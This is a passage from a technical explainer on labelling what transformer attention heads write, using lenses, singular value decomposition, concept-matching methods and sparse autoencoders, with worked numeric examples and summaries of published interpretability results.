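A token reading would probably miss such a signal. At a cosine similarity of 0.053, only about 0.3% of an output's squared length lies along the word's direction. If 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's vocabulary, had randomly oriented vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the best match by chance would have a similarity of about 0.06, so the correct word could easily rank below tokens that match by accident. Busigin and Pinter could detect the signal because they knew in advance which word to look for.

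The whole word would be the wrong label for these outputs, even if they were read perfectly. Busigin and Pinter also compared words that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food" when split after "fo". The attention outputs at the second piece were almost the same (average cosine similarity 0.95), and swapping them closed only 1% of the gap, while swapping the outputs of the MLP in that layer closed 53%. The heads therefore pass on something about "fo", and the MLP combines it with the second piece to form the word. "Preceded by 'fo'" would be a better label than "folder", but the unembedding matrix has no direction for it.

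### Token directions for the middle layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers a dictionary that changes from layer to layer. Its Jacobian lens starts from the effect that a small change to the residual stream has on the final layer. The matrix of these effects is called a Jacobian, and the method averages it over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

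Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream in layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and the average includes the effects on position $t$ and all later positions. The rows of $W_U J_\ell$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, are the token directions for layer $\ell$. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

For example, suppose the layers after a certain head rotate every vector by 90 degrees, so that the head's output of (0, 2) becomes (2, 0) by the final layer. The unembedding vector for "red" is (1, 0), so the logit lens gives the head a score of 0 for "red". The Jacobian lens uses (0, 1) as the direction for "red" in that layer and gives a score of 2.

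In tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens agreed closely in the last several layers, but only the Jacobian lens found readable content in earlier layers. The Jacobian lens also avoids a weakness of the tuned lens, because it measures what a vector causes instead of what it correlates with. It is therefore probably the better dictionary for middle layers. It does not help with the word-building heads of Llama 2-7B, because its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of a model. In its standard form, it has labels only for single tokens, like the logit lens.

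The dictionary also covers only a small part of the residual stream's content. Combinations of up to about 25 token directions never explained more than 10% of the stream's variance. But that small part can strongly affect the model's output. In one experiment, researchers prompted the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They took the vectors for two items and split each into a part along token directions, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the token parts brought the new item into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders, rescaled to the same size.

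These decompositions concern the residual stream, but the lens is linear before its final normalisation. The same directions can therefore label a head's output if the Jacobian is taken from the point where the head adds that output to the residual stream. This is most likely to be useful for heads that copy token directions from one position to another. The researchers identified such heads from their weights and set the outputs of the top 1% in the middle layers to zero. The model's top prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. However, the model reported a concept that the researchers had added to its residual stream in only 9% of trials, down from 54%. Direct logit attribution on ordinary text would have given little reason to study these heads.

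## Labelling the directions in a head's weights

TextSpan and Head Pursuit start from recorded outputs, so their labels depend on the images or prompts the analyst chose. A head's value–output matrix is the same for every input. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into directions an analyst can label without running the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the directions correspond to concepts.

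### Pairs of directions

A head in ViT-L/14 has 64 pairs of singular vectors. If $a_k$ is the input direction of a pair, $b_k$ its output direction and $\sigma_k$ its singular value, the matrix is

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, b_k a_k^T$$

Let $\bar{x}_i = \sum_j A_{ij} x_j$ be the attention-weighted sum of the source vectors. Apart from any constant bias, the head output is then

$$h_i = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\,(a_k \cdot \bar{x}_i)\, b_k$$

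The head's weights alone determine its output directions, and only the coefficients of those directions change from input to input. The directions will form a labelled basis once each one has a label.

The decomposition also avoids the ambiguity in the head's 64 internal numbers, because it depends only on the value–output matrix. If the singular values all differ, only the shared sign of each pair $a_k$ and $b_k$ is arbitrary, because flipping both signs leaves the matrix unchanged.

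The pairs with the largest singular values give the best approximation to the matrix, but they don't necessarily contribute most of a typical output. For example, the earlier matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 5) and (0, 1) into (2, 0). If the weighted sum of sources is (0.1, 1), the output is (2, 0.5), most of which comes from the pair with the smaller singular value. The output directions are guaranteed to match the principal components of the head's outputs only if the weighted sums vary equally in all directions.

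### Early token readings

In 2022, Dar and colleagues interpreted language models' weights by multiplying them by token vectors, which turns a weight matrix into scores for tokens. That year, Millidge and Black also listed the tokens closest to the singular vectors of GPT-2's weight matrices and found that many of the lists had a clear theme.

MAPS, which Elhelo and Geva introduced in 2024, describes a head's whole mapping from source tokens to output tokens. If $e_s$ is the embedding of source token $s$, then $u_t \cdot W_{OV}\, e_s$ measures how much the head raises the logit of token $t$ when it attends to $s$. Ranking the output tokens by this score gives a list for each source token. An analyst can check whether a head maps countries to capitals by counting how often the right capital is near the top of a country's list. A copying head would put each token near the top of its own list.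 MAPS can therefore capture a rule that a set of labels such as "say Paris" would miss. However, it uses only the source token's embedding, whereas in later layers the residual stream at that position also contains information from the rest of the text.

Gentile and colleagues object that lists of nearest tokens often miss part of a vector's meaning. If a direction represents "a red apple" and the vocabulary has only "red" and "apple", the nearest label is one word or the other.

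### How SITH labels a direction

Gentile and colleagues' method for CLIP, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), describes each direction as a sum of concepts:

1. Split the head's value–output matrix into its 64 pairs of singular vectors.
2. Apply CLIP's final layer normalisation and projection matrix to an output direction, and scale the result to length 1.
3. Subtract the average image vector from the result and the average concept vector from every concept, then rescale them all to length 1. This is the correction for the modality gap.
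4. Approximate the direction by a weighted sum of a few concepts, usually five, with no negative weights.

Gentile and colleagues call SITH data-free, but they report in their supplement that they computed the average image vector from CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned images. SITH therefore needs image data for this average, but it doesn't need recorded head outputs.

The last step uses an algorithm called COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit). Like the matching pursuit behind Head Pursuit, it chooses one concept at a time and refits all the weights after each choice. It differs in how it scores the candidates. In the supplement's pseudocode, the score of a concept $\gamma$ is

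$$\text{score}(\gamma) = e \cdot \gamma + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \gamma \cdot s$$

where $e$ is the remainder and $S$ is the set of concepts chosen so far. The first term favours concepts that explain what is left of the direction. The second favours concepts similar to those already on the list, and is zero for the first choice. With $\lambda = 0$, COMP becomes ordinary non-negative matching pursuit. Gentile and colleagues mostly use 0.3.

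For example, suppose the pool contains "red" as (1, 0, 0), "scarlet" as (0.96, 0, 0.28) and "apple" as (0, 1, 0). The direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) is a mixture of "red" and "apple", but its two nearest concepts are "red" and "scarlet", so a nearest-concept list misses "apple". Both versions of matching pursuit start with "red", which leaves (0, 0.6, 0), and then score the other two concepts. The table also shows a direction with a smaller "apple" component.

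| Direction | Remainder after "red" | Plain scores | COMP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0) | apple 0.6, scarlet 0 | apple 0.6, scarlet 0.288 |
| (0.96, 0.28, 0) | (0, 0.28, 0) | apple 0.28, scarlet 0 | apple 0.28, scarlet 0.288 |

For the direction with less apple, COMP selects "scarlet", although "scarlet" explains none of the remainder. Refitting then gives "scarlet" a weight of zero. The resulting list is more coherent than "red, apple" but less complete.

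One of SITH's lists has a milder version of this. Its labels and weights are "ceiling floor" (0.177), "outdoor ceiling" (0.117), "ceiling under roof" (0.069), "something ceiling" (0.068) and "ceiling" (0.014). The plainest label has the smallest weight because the other phrases already cover most of what it could add.

### How well the concepts fit

Gentile and colleagues labelled the heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 using ConceptNet, a collection of 1.35 million words and phrases. The top direction of one head in layer 20 has the labels "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which have little in common except the number two. Other labels are strange. The top label of a direction that seems to be about dresses is "iliotibial band", a band of tissue in the thigh.

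Gentile and colleagues compared three ways of choosing concepts. They measured fidelity by the cosine similarity between a direction and its reconstruction, and asked GPT-5-mini to rate the coherence of each list from 1 to 5. Nearest-concept lists were coherent but reconstructed the directions poorly, even with 50 concepts. Plain matching pursuit reconstructed them well but chose less coherent lists, and COMP scored between the two on both measures. COMP selects partly for similarity between labels, so the coherence ratings don't show that a direction has a single meaning.

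No method reconstructed every direction perfectly. Gentile and colleagues suggest that some directions contain information that no concept describes. The measurement also adds some error, because CLIP's projection matrix reduces 1,024 dimensions to 768 and the reconstruction has to be mapped back. A random direction would lose about a quarter of its squared length this way, which would limit the cosine similarity to about 0.87 even with perfect labels.

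ConceptNet gave better reconstructions than three smaller pools, including TextSpan's 3,498 descriptions. A larger pool fits better partly by chance. If concept vectors pointed in random directions in CLIP's 768-dimensional space, the best single match would have a cosine similarity of about 0.13 in a pool the size of TextSpan's and about 0.18 in a pool the size of ConceptNet's.

In another test, Gentile and colleagues found the CC12M images most similar to each direction and had a model that accepts images rate how well they fitted the labels. The ratings were high, especially in the last layer. But the test compares each direction with the whole residual stream at the class token, which every earlier component contributes to. It is therefore better evidence that the label fits the direction than that this particular head writes the direction on those images.

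The input directions are harder to label. In a location head in layer 22, one pair has the input label "street" and the output label "event rooms", and another has "house rooms" and "outdoor locations". In a colour head, one pair has "yellow" as input and "blue" as output. Taken literally, these last labels mean that a yellow patch would make the image representation bluer. Perhaps some heads do write such contrasts, but the input labels may also be wrong. CLIP's projection matrix is meant for the final class token, but here it is used to label what a head takes from image patches several steps earlier. Gentile and colleagues found slightly lower fidelity for input directions, which they attribute to this mismatch. Fidelity for output directions also fell in earlier layers.

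Because the signs are arbitrary and COMP uses only positive weights, its list describes whichever end of a direction the software returns. If the head's coefficient on that direction is usually negative, the list describes the opposite of what the head normally adds.

### Editing CLIP one direction at a time

TextSpan's test on Waterbirds removed whole location heads, whereas SITH can remove only the location directions within a head. Gentile and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate how strongly each of the 4,096 label lists in the last four layers described an outdoor location. They then set the singular value to zero for every direction whose list scored 3 or more out of 5.

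| Waterbirds accuracy | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random singular values removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| TextSpan's location heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| SITH's location directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing the same number of random singular values slightly lowered worst-group accuracy, so the labels evidently identify directions connected with the background. However, removing these directions has an advantage of only 2.6 points over removing whole heads. Gentile and colleagues also recomputed the TextSpan result with zero ablation, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues had reached 72.9% with mean ablation. Whether the ablation uses zero or the mean may therefore matter as much as whether it removes heads or directions.

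The method had much smaller effects on other tasks. To improve classification, Gentile and colleagues raised the singular values of directions whose labels resembled concepts related to the classes, and lowered the others by up to 20%. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures and from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft. Random scaling lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

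They also tried to make CLIP return safe content in response to unsafe queries. They set strongly unsafe directions to zero and gave moderately unsafe ones a singular value of −1, which reverses them. The share of queries with the matching safe item among the top ten results rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%. The gains may have been small because unsafe concepts are spread over many directions, or because much of the relevant information comes from earlier layers or MLPs.

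Labels can also describe how training changes a head. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on flowers, pets and birds, then decomposed the difference between the old and new value–output matrices. The top directions for flowers had labels such as "alpine flowers", and a language model judged most directions relevant to the new task. The standard was lenient, since a direction counted as relevant if one label in five was, and anything related to nature counted as relevant to flowers.

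### Why singular vectors might match features

Singular vectors are perpendicular to one another, but the vectors of related concepts usually aren't. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) explains why singular vectors might still match concept vectors. The explanation is about the query–key matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, which determines where a head attends, so it doesn't directly justify labels for what a head writes.

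One experiment used a small model in which each token is a sum of features, and a head should attend to a key if the key contains one particular feature and the query contains another. The model had 20 features in 10 dimensions. It was also trained to recover the features from the tokens, which penalised overlap between the features' directions. After training, the head's query-key matrix had one large singular value. Its input and output directions matched the two features that the head needed, and the other features had become perpendicular to both.

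Franco and colleagues also prove a result for fixed features. If the columns of $X$ are the features that can occur in the query and $x_1$ is the one that matters, training makes the corresponding singular vector proportional to

$$(XX^T)^{-1} x_1$$

When the features are spread evenly in all directions, $XX^T$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the singular vector points along $x_1$. Otherwise, the singular vector is tilted away from $x_1$. Suppose the features are "red" at (1, 0) and "red square" at (0.8, 0.6), and the head should respond only to "red". The formula gives the direction (0.6, −0.8). This direction is a good detector for "red" because it is perpendicular to "red square" and so doesn't respond to it. But its cosine similarity with "red" is only 0.6, so it isn't the direction that represents "red".

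The tilt may be tolerable in practice. Franco and colleagues estimated how unevenly GPT-2's features are spread, using sparse autoencoder directions as a stand-in for the features. When they imposed similar unevenness on their small model, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, 20 pairs of features aligned with 20 pairs of singular vectors. The pairs had different strengths, which helps because singular vectors are well defined only when their singular values differ. When a head needed more features than it had dimensions, some features began to share directions, but most singular vectors still matched a feature.

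Franco and colleagues couldn't observe the true features of real language models, so they tested a consequence of the theory. If singular vectors match features, a head's preference for one token over others should come from only a few of its singular pairs. They examined GPT-2 and Pythia-160M on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". In the Pythia heads known to matter for this task, one to four pairs typically accounted for the preference.

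That count can be misleadingly low because some contributions can be negative. If the contributions are 3, 2, −2 and −2, they total 1, and the first pair alone exceeds that. A separate measure of how concentrated the contributions are provides better evidence. In Pythia, the contributions became more concentrated during training, but this increase disappeared when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors and left the singular values unchanged, so the particular directions matter. Some heads were much less concentrated than others, and the largest contributions often came from pairs with the smallest singular values.

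A similar argument could apply to value–output matrices. If a head maps several perpendicular features to output directions that are also perpendicular to each other, one for each feature, and does so with a different strength for each, the singular pairs recover the features exactly. The theorem about attention doesn't establish whether training pushes value–output matrices towards this arrangement.

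### Changing single directions in language models

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested whether GPT-2 Small depends on particular singular directions. They trained a weight between 0 and 1 for every direction in the model's attention heads and MLPs. Training rewarded predictions close to the original model's and penalised large weights. For the value–output matrices and MLPs, they replaced the share of each direction that the weight removed with the same direction's activity on a slightly altered prompt.

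On sentences that should end with "he" or "she", the pruned model kept about 3% of the directions and reached 75% accuracy, compared with 77% for the full model. On the Mary and John task, it kept about 9% and accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. On a task that asks for a later year than the one in the prompt, it kept about 5%, but its exact-match score was only 0.33. A few directions are evidently enough for some narrow tasks, but they may be useless for anything else the heads do.

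Ahmad and colleagues then labelled some of the value–output directions with tokens. For instance, the second direction of head 7 in layer 9 has top tokens such as "his" and "he". Its average input reading was +0.115 on prompts about men and −0.453 on prompts about women. The direction therefore lowers "he" after a woman's name more than it raises "he" after a man's, which the label "he" doesn't convey.

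To test for a causal effect, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the readings of the gender directions with the average readings for the other gender. They added the resulting change to the final residual stream, sometimes after scaling it.

| Change multiplied by | "He" predictions that became "she" | "She" predictions that became "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

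Without amplification, the swap reversed most "he" predictions but very few "she" predictions. It moved the average difference between the two logits by about 3.6 for male prompts and 1.8 for female prompts, so other parts of the model must supply much of the evidence for "she". Making the change five times larger reversed every prediction, which shows that the directions can control the answer but doesn't measure their usual influence. The test also covers only direct effects. As in Head Pursuit's caption test, arithmetic guarantees some effect on the labelled words, so the size of the unamplified change is the informative result.

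In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) label each direction by describing the texts in which a token's vector extends furthest along it. They applied an automatic labelling tool to the top three singular vectors on the query, key and value sides of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. For the value–output matrix, they therefore labelled the input directions. Unlike COMP, their procedure can label both signs of a direction.

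One head in layer 11 has a query direction for festivals, a key direction for months and holidays, and a value direction for pumpkin spice and Halloween. It attends strongly from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". When Cho and colleagues set the singular value of the matching query–key pair to zero, that attention weakened. This supports the query and key labels, but not the value label, which describes what the head moves.

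Cho and colleagues scored each label by how well it predicted which texts activated the direction. Many labels scored zero, while the labels they published as examples scored between 0.67 and 1. Random guessing would score 0.14. They warn against treating high scores as evidence that the directions are meaningful, because other researchers have obtained plausible labels for random directions. They also note that one singular vector may combine several meanings, or one meaning may be spread over several vectors.

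### When the directions mislead

Singular vectors are perpendicular, so a head that writes two overlapping concepts can't have both as singular vectors. Suppose a head maps the input (1, 0) to "red" at (1, 0), and the input (0, 1) to "red square" at (0.8, 0.6). The first output direction is about (0.95, 0.32), midway between the two concepts. The second is about (−0.32, 0.95), which means something like "square and not red". The singular vectors reproduce the matrix, but neither output direction matches a concept that the head writes. COMP can describe the midway direction as a mixture, but the list won't show that the head writes the parts separately. Some methods that decompose the parameters of several heads together don't require perpendicular directions, but they need data.

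When two singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the head's weights can turn their singular vectors a lot. Suppose a head turns (1, 0) into (3.01, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 2.99). Its singular vectors lie along the axes. If it instead turns (1, 0) into (3, 0.01) and (0, 1) into (0.01, 3), they lie along the diagonals, 45 degrees away, although the head does almost the same thing. If the two singular values are exactly equal, any perpendicular pair in the plane is equally valid. In both cases it makes more sense to label the plane than the individual directions.

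Real heads can come close to this. In head 7 of GPT-2's layer 9, the top direction has a singular value of 9.23 and tokens such as "they", while the "he" direction has a singular value of 8.87. Changing the matrix by only 0.18 in the right places, about 2% of either singular value, would turn both directions by 22.5 degrees. The two directions still have quite distinct tokens, so near ties don't always produce meaningless directions. Gentile and colleagues found that CLIP's output directions moved little during fine-tuning, as measured by a similarity score that gives more weight to large singular values.

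A large singular value can also belong to a direction that makes no difference to the task. The top direction of head 7 in GPT-2's layer 11 has a singular value of 22.07 and gendered tokens such as "her" and "herself", but its average reading was nearly the same on prompts about men (0.755) and prompts about women (0.774). Multiplied by the singular value, this is a difference of only about 0.4 in the head's output along that direction. For a "she" direction in layer 10 with a singular value of 9.15, the difference is about 8.5. The training procedure that chose directions for the pronoun task gave the layer 11 direction a weight of almost zero.

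A singular vector pair with a large singular value may still add little to the head's output if the input it requires rarely occurs. The weights show which directions a head can write, but measuring how much of each it actually writes requires running the model on data.

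## Learning the directions first and labelling them afterwards

TextSpan and Head Pursuit choose from directions that already have names, whereas sparse autoencoders learn the directions first. Training finds a set of directions that can reconstruct each recorded output by combining only a few of them. An analyst then names each direction by studying the inputs that activate it. This method can find concepts that a fixed list leaves out, but it loses the advantage of having names that were set before anyone looked at the head.

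### The equation and the loss

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. For a recorded vector $a$, the encoder computes a list of activations $f$, usually many more than $a$ has dimensions:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from learned directions $d_j$, which analysts usually call features:

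$$\hat{a} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

In a labelled basis, the activations $f_j$ are the coefficients, $b_{\text{dec}}$ takes the place of the average output, and $a - \hat{a}$ is the remainder. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, give the usual training loss, which for each recorded vector is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

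The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activations, so training favours descriptions with only a few active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Every direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could halve all activations and double all directions, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations, a rule called TopK.

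Activations can't be negative, so a head that writes "red" on some inputs and the opposite of "red" on others needs two features. This removes the confusion over signs that affects Head Pursuit and singular vectors.

### One dictionary for all the heads in a layer

Each layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 heads, and each head produces a weighted sum of value vectors, which is 64 numbers long. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) join the 12 sums into one vector of 768 numbers and train one autoencoder per layer on these vectors. Most of the autoencoders have a dictionary of 24,576 features.

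They combine the heads because the model may spread a feature over several of them, and an autoencoder trained on one head would capture only part of such a feature. They also take the vectors before the output matrix, since that matrix adds the heads together and makes it hard to tell which head contributed what. The output matrix is linear, so they expect to find the same features on either side of it. Multiplying a feature's direction by the output matrix gives the vector that the feature adds to the residual stream, and multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the feature promotes.

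### From a feature back to heads and positions

A feature's row in the encoder matrix, $w$, has one slice $w_k$ for each head. If $r_k$ is head $k$'s weighted sum of values, the feature's activation before the ReLU is, apart from fixed biases,

$$w \cdot r = \sum_k w_k \cdot r_k = \sum_k \sum_j A_{kj}\,(w_k \cdot v_{kj})$$

where $A_{kj}$ is the head's attention weight on source position $j$ and $v_{kj}$ is the value there. The first sum splits the activation by head and the second splits it further by position. Both splits are exact as long as the attention weights stay at their recorded values. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution.

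For example, suppose a layer has two heads with two internal dimensions each. The heads' weighted sums are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the feature's encoder slices are (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). The heads contribute 2 and 1, so the first head supplies two-thirds of the total. Suppose the first head's sum came from two sources, one with value (0.5, 1) and attention weight 0.8, and the other with value (8, 1) and attention weight 0.2. These sources contribute 0.4 and 1.6, so the source with less attention contributes four times as much.

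This calculation applies to one input at a time. To assign a feature to heads in general, Kissane and colleagues use the decoder. They cut the feature's direction $d$ into one slice per head and compare the lengths:

$$\text{share of head } k = \frac{\|d_k\|}{\sum_j \|d_j\|}$$

If the slices are (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8), the shares are 43% and 57%. The second head then has the larger share by weight, even though the first contributed more on the example input.

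The lengths depend on the arbitrary coordinates inside a head. Doubling a head's value matrix and halving its output matrix would make its slice twice as long without changing the model's output. In the example, doing this to the first head would make its slice (1.2, 0) before rescaling and raise its share from 43% to 60%. Multiplying each slice by its head's output matrix before measuring it would remove this ambiguity.

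### Features for copying, context and counting

To label a feature, Kissane and colleagues looked at its 20 strongest examples, some random weaker ones, the tokens it promotes, and the heads and source positions that contribute to it. Three families of features recurred across the models they studied:

- Induction features predict a particular token because it followed the current token earlier. One activates on the second "black" in a text that has already mentioned a blackboard, and it promotes "board".
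- Local context features track something short-lived, such as being inside a question.
- High-level context features track the subject of a passage, such as pets.

GPT-2 Small also has features for counting upwards, such as one that promotes "17" after an earlier "16".

The average number of features active at a time ranged from 3 to 21 across the layers of GPT-2 Small. Kissane and colleagues replaced each layer's attention output with its reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions worsened, compared with setting the output to zero. The reconstructions avoided between 76% and 99% of the damage caused by zeroing. They acknowledge that zeroing a whole layer's output is a harsh comparison, so these percentages may make the autoencoders look better than they are.

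Two of the researchers also judged 30 random features per layer, leaving out features that almost never activate. They found a clear explanation for 80% on average, ranging from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in three layers. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for layer 8 runs from 41% to 77%. In one layer of the larger Gemma-2B, 90 features were active on average and 66% of the sample had a clear explanation.

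The researchers tested the "board" feature, which comes from a two-layer model, more closely. It did not activate on repeated sequences that didn't involve "board", so it doesn't detect repetition in general. It also did not activate in a sentence about fingernails on a chalkboard until the researchers added an earlier "chalkboard" to copy from, so predicting "board" isn't enough to activate it. These tests make "board is next because it came next before" a much better label than either "repetition" or "board".

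### Every head in GPT-2 Small

For each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, Kissane and colleagues examined the ten features in which that head had the largest share. Early heads mostly had features for single tokens and pairs of tokens. Features in the middle layers were more abstract, with groups for reasoning, justification, time and distance. Features in the last layer were less abstract again, mostly for grammar and completing word pairs.

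All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads. The other 130, about 90% of all the heads, appear to have at least two different functions, and the polysemanticity estimate comes from this share.

The estimate could undercount a head's jobs if all ten features come from its main job and a smaller one is missed. It could overcount them if the autoencoder learned misleading features, or if the features follow a common rule too abstract to notice in a small sample. The count also depends on how broadly one defines a job. A head with features for pets, football and cooking has three jobs if each subject counts separately, but only one if its job is to track the subject.

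Head 2 of layer 10 had autoencoder features for copying digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and for completing web addresses. Kissane and colleagues checked both roles without the autoencoder by building a dataset for each task and ablating each head in the layer. Ablating head 2 hurt performance the most on both tasks.

### Telling two induction heads apart

Language models often have several induction heads that seem to do the same job. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, heads 1 and 5. When Kissane and colleagues examined the heads' features, those of head 1 tended to activate only after at least two matching tokens, as when "A B C ... A B" leads to C, while those of head 5 mostly needed a single match.

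They then used random repeated sequences to measure how much attention each head paid to the token that had come next the first time. Head 5's average attention was already about 0.7 after one matching token. Head 1's rose from less than 0.3 to more than 0.7 as the match became longer.

They also took real passages with longer matches and replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens, leaving only a one-token match. Head 1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's remained at 0.43. The hypothesis came from the autoencoder features, and the evidence for it comes from attention weights. The heads differ in when they copy, which a list of the tokens they promote might not show.

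### The word "and" in the Mary and John task

The autoencoders also answered a question about the Mary and John task, where "and" joins the two names and the model has to complete a later clause in which John gives someone a drink. Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how GPT-2 Small arrives at "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" is repeated and pass on a signal about its position, which makes later heads attend less to "John" and copy "Mary". Wang and colleagues did not determine what kind of position the signal describes.

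Kissane and colleagues removed the features of layer 5 one at a time and found three that clearly mattered. All three seemed to activate on a repeated name that had appeared just before or just after "and". This suggested that the signal depends on whether the name came before or after "and", rather than on its place in the sentence or its distance from the repetition.

To test this, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. One set of prompts had different names and extra text that shifted every position, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". With these outputs, the model kept 93% of its average preference for the correct name, on a scale where setting the outputs to zero gives 0%. When the altered prompts differed from the originals only in using "alongside" instead of "and", it kept 43%.

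The word "and" evidently matters a great deal. But 43% is well above zero, so some of the useful signal remains without it, perhaps because "alongside" partly plays the same role.

### Dictionaries built from known variables

Makelov and colleagues used the same task to ask how good a learned dictionary could be. Three variables describe each prompt: the repeated name, the other name, and which of them comes first. For each value of a variable, such as "the repeated name is John", they averaged the head outputs over all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average:

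$$u_{\text{John}} = \text{average output when the repeated name is John} - \text{overall average output}$$

Adding one such direction per variable to the overall average approximates the output well. These directions form a labelled basis whose labels are correct by construction, but the analyst must already know the task's variables.

To change "John" to "Paul" in this basis, an analyst subtracts the "John" direction and adds the "Paul" direction. Makelov and colleagues compared such edits with replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt that contained the new value. The two methods led to the same prediction more than 80% of the time. This is weak evidence for the repeated name, because the prediction was often the same without any edit.

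Autoencoders did worse, even though Makelov and colleagues let an algorithm choose the best features to exchange, regardless of their labels. Autoencoders trained on prompts from the task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that the model should predict, but they needed more features for each edit. Autoencoders trained on ordinary web text often needed 32 or more, and performed about as well as task-trained autoencoders whose directions had stayed at their random starting values.

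That comparison is discouraging for labels learned from general text, though Makelov and colleagues did not tune their autoencoders thoroughly. It doesn't contradict the finding about "and", because a feature can correspond to the right variable even when the dictionary spreads that variable over too many features to edit it neatly. Makelov and colleagues found many features in the web-text autoencoders that matched the task's variables, and these were consistent with what earlier work had established about each head.

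They also identified two ways in which a dictionary can misrepresent known variables. Both examples come from the queries of a head in layer 10, not from its output:

- The queries contain both names, and removing either one changes the model's preference by a similar amount. The autoencoders found features for many of the names to be predicted but few for the repeated names, whose vectors are slightly shorter. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the stronger vectors, more features for the repeated names appeared. They call this feature occlusion.
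- The order of the names has only two values, but the autoencoders often split it into ten or more features that activated on different prompts for no clear reason. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this over-splitting in a toy model. There, an autoencoder with enough random features achieved a lower loss than one with exactly the two correct features, even with unlimited data.

The over-splitting result shows that the loss itself can favour the wrong dictionary, so better training won't necessarily fix the labels.

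### Compressing outputs to find a circuit

A small dictionary can be useful without labels. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, use one to find the heads that take part in a task, which form part of a "circuit". They train it on only ten prompts. Five have a correct continuation, and the other five are similar but have none, such as versions of the Mary and John task in which a third person does the giving.

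Their autoencoder has 200 features for head outputs of 768 dimensions, so it has to compress them. For each head and prompt, they average the output over positions and keep only the index of the most active feature as a code. A head's score is the share of its distinct codes that occur only on prompts with a correct continuation. For example, if a head has codes 3, 7 and 12 on prompts with a correct continuation and codes 7 and 9 on the other prompts, its score is 0.5, because two of its four codes (3 and 12) occur only with correct continuations.

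On three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand, this score separated the circuit's heads from the others better than three established methods did. The one exception was a variant that scores pairs of heads, which did worse than an older method on the task of completing Python documentation. The whole procedure took less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 Small.

The codes show which heads behave differently, but not what those heads write. A head that merely responds to the third name could also have different codes, so the result depends on how well the prompts isolate the task. O'Neill and Bui's method is therefore a quick way to choose heads for labelling, but the labelling itself requires another method.

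### A separate encoder for each head

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue against training a shared encoder on all the heads together. They study typographic attacks, such as writing "Goose" over a picture of a cat so that CLIP classifies it as a goose. To find the heads responsible, they need features that each belong to one head, but a shared encoder allows every feature to draw on all of them.

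They therefore train a transcoder, which resembles an autoencoder but predicts a later vector instead of rebuilding its input. Each head has its own encoder $W_k$, and one decoder predicts the layer's whole attention output $o$:

$$f = \sigma\left(\text{Concat}(W_1 r_1, \dots, W_h r_h) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{o} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ keeps the 128 largest activations. Each feature now takes its input from a single head, but the shared decoder allows the feature's direction to lie outside that head's output space. If two heads tend to act together, a feature computed from one could help predict what the other writes.

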